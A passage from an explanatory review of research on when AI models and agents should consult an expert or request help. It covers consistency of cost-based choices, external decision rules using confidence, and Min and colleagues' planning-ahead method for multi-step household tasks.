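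But the trained models were less consistent. An expert with 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.2 is worth the same as one with 80% accuracy and a cost of 0.1, so a model should make the same choice in both cases. You et al. tested groups of three equivalent offers and found that a model's choices differed in 5–10% of groups before training and 11–31% after. Consistency alone is a poor goal, since a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. One version, trained with a single waiting cost, was inconsistent in under 1% of groups, but its choices hardly changed when the value of asking did.

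A simple program outside the model can also decide when to ask for help. In a separate test, eight models could answer each of 2,000 trivia questions themselves or consult Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. You et al. stored both answers to every question and had a program choose between them by comparing the model's calibrated stated confidence with the value of asking. The program's choices earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices between the same answers.

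A simpler program that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in the particular question did just as well, earning 0.185 to 0.276 points more than the models did. The design of the test explains part of this result. Of the 18 scoring conditions, four made asking worth less than 0 points, and three made asking better than answering alone even at a confidence of 1. Confidence could not change the choice in those seven conditions. In the other eleven, it mattered only for questions where the confidence and the model's average accuracy were on opposite sides of the threshold.

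The program also assumed that the expert was 64% accurate on every question. This overstates the value of asking on hard questions if the expert finds them hard too, as the helper did in Shaikh's test. Most of the gain therefore came from taking the costs into account. The model's confidence on each question should matter more when costs are moderate and the confidence score separates easy questions from hard ones well.

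### Requests during a longer task

A good estimate and a sensible threshold can still fail when a task has many steps. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simulated household tasks, such as finding an object that a person has described vaguely and may have moved. They cite Kuhn et al. (2023) as a source of confidence estimates, but warn that such estimates may fail on data unlike the training data, citing Xiao et al. (2022). They instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each step, the probability that the agent would complete the task. The same warning applies to this model because it also learned from examples.

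The estimate worked well for deciding when to give up on a task. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a threshold on the lowest probability reached during a task correctly predicted success or failure in 90% of the harder test tasks, compared with 77% for always predicting failure.

The same approach failed when the agent could request help for one step at a time. The table shows results for a small Llama agent on the harder tasks, with a better-trained version of the same model as the helper.

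| When the agent gets help | Tasks completed | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 |
| At every step | 68% | 7.8 |
| At random, aiming for 10% of steps | 48% | 1.1 |
| At random, aiming for 30% of steps | 50% | 2.9 |
| Below a threshold, aiming for 10% of steps | 43% | 1.0 |
| Below a threshold, aiming for 30% of steps | 43% | 1.8 |
| By planning ahead, medium cost per request | 63% | 1.0 |
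| By planning ahead, low cost per request | 60% | 2.2 |

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to control passing back and forth between the helper and the weaker agent. After the helper takes one good step, the estimated chance of success rises above the threshold and the weaker agent takes over again. It soon gets stuck, the estimate falls and the helper returns. The threshold detects when the agent is in trouble but doesn't account for what will happen after the help ends.

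Their remedy takes later steps into account. Let S be the chance of completing the task from the current step, M the expected number of requests from then on, and r the cost of each request. The value of a choice is S − r × M, so the agent should ask when

S(ask) − S(continue) > r × [M(ask) − M(continue)]

Suppose the penalty r for each request is 0.2, and asking would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. If one request is enough, the agent should ask, because the gain of 0.3 is larger than the penalty. If the agent will get stuck again and need two more requests to reach 0.7, the total penalty is 0.6 and it should continue alone.

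Min and colleagues find these values as follows:

1. Run the agent on 1,000 training tasks with help at random steps, and count how often each choice leads from one situation to another.
2. Use these counts and the estimated chances of success to calculate the best choice in each situation for a given r. This takes minutes and needs no further help.
3. Adjust r until the expected number of requests fits the budget.
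4. Train a language model to copy the resulting choices, so that it can handle new situations.

A user of this method sets a budget for requests, rather than a target success rate as in KnowNo. Min and colleagues' formula for the difference in requests also multiplies each count by a chance of success. That factor doesn't follow from their definition of value, so their rule only approximates the one above.

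Even so, the approximation nearly matched constant help with about one request per task. But each test set had only 40 tasks. At that rate of requests, the model completed 25 tasks when it planned ahead and 19 when it asked at random, a difference of 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. Planning ahead had a larger advantage over the threshold, eight tasks, and also did better than the threshold on a simpler set of tasks and with another kind of help.
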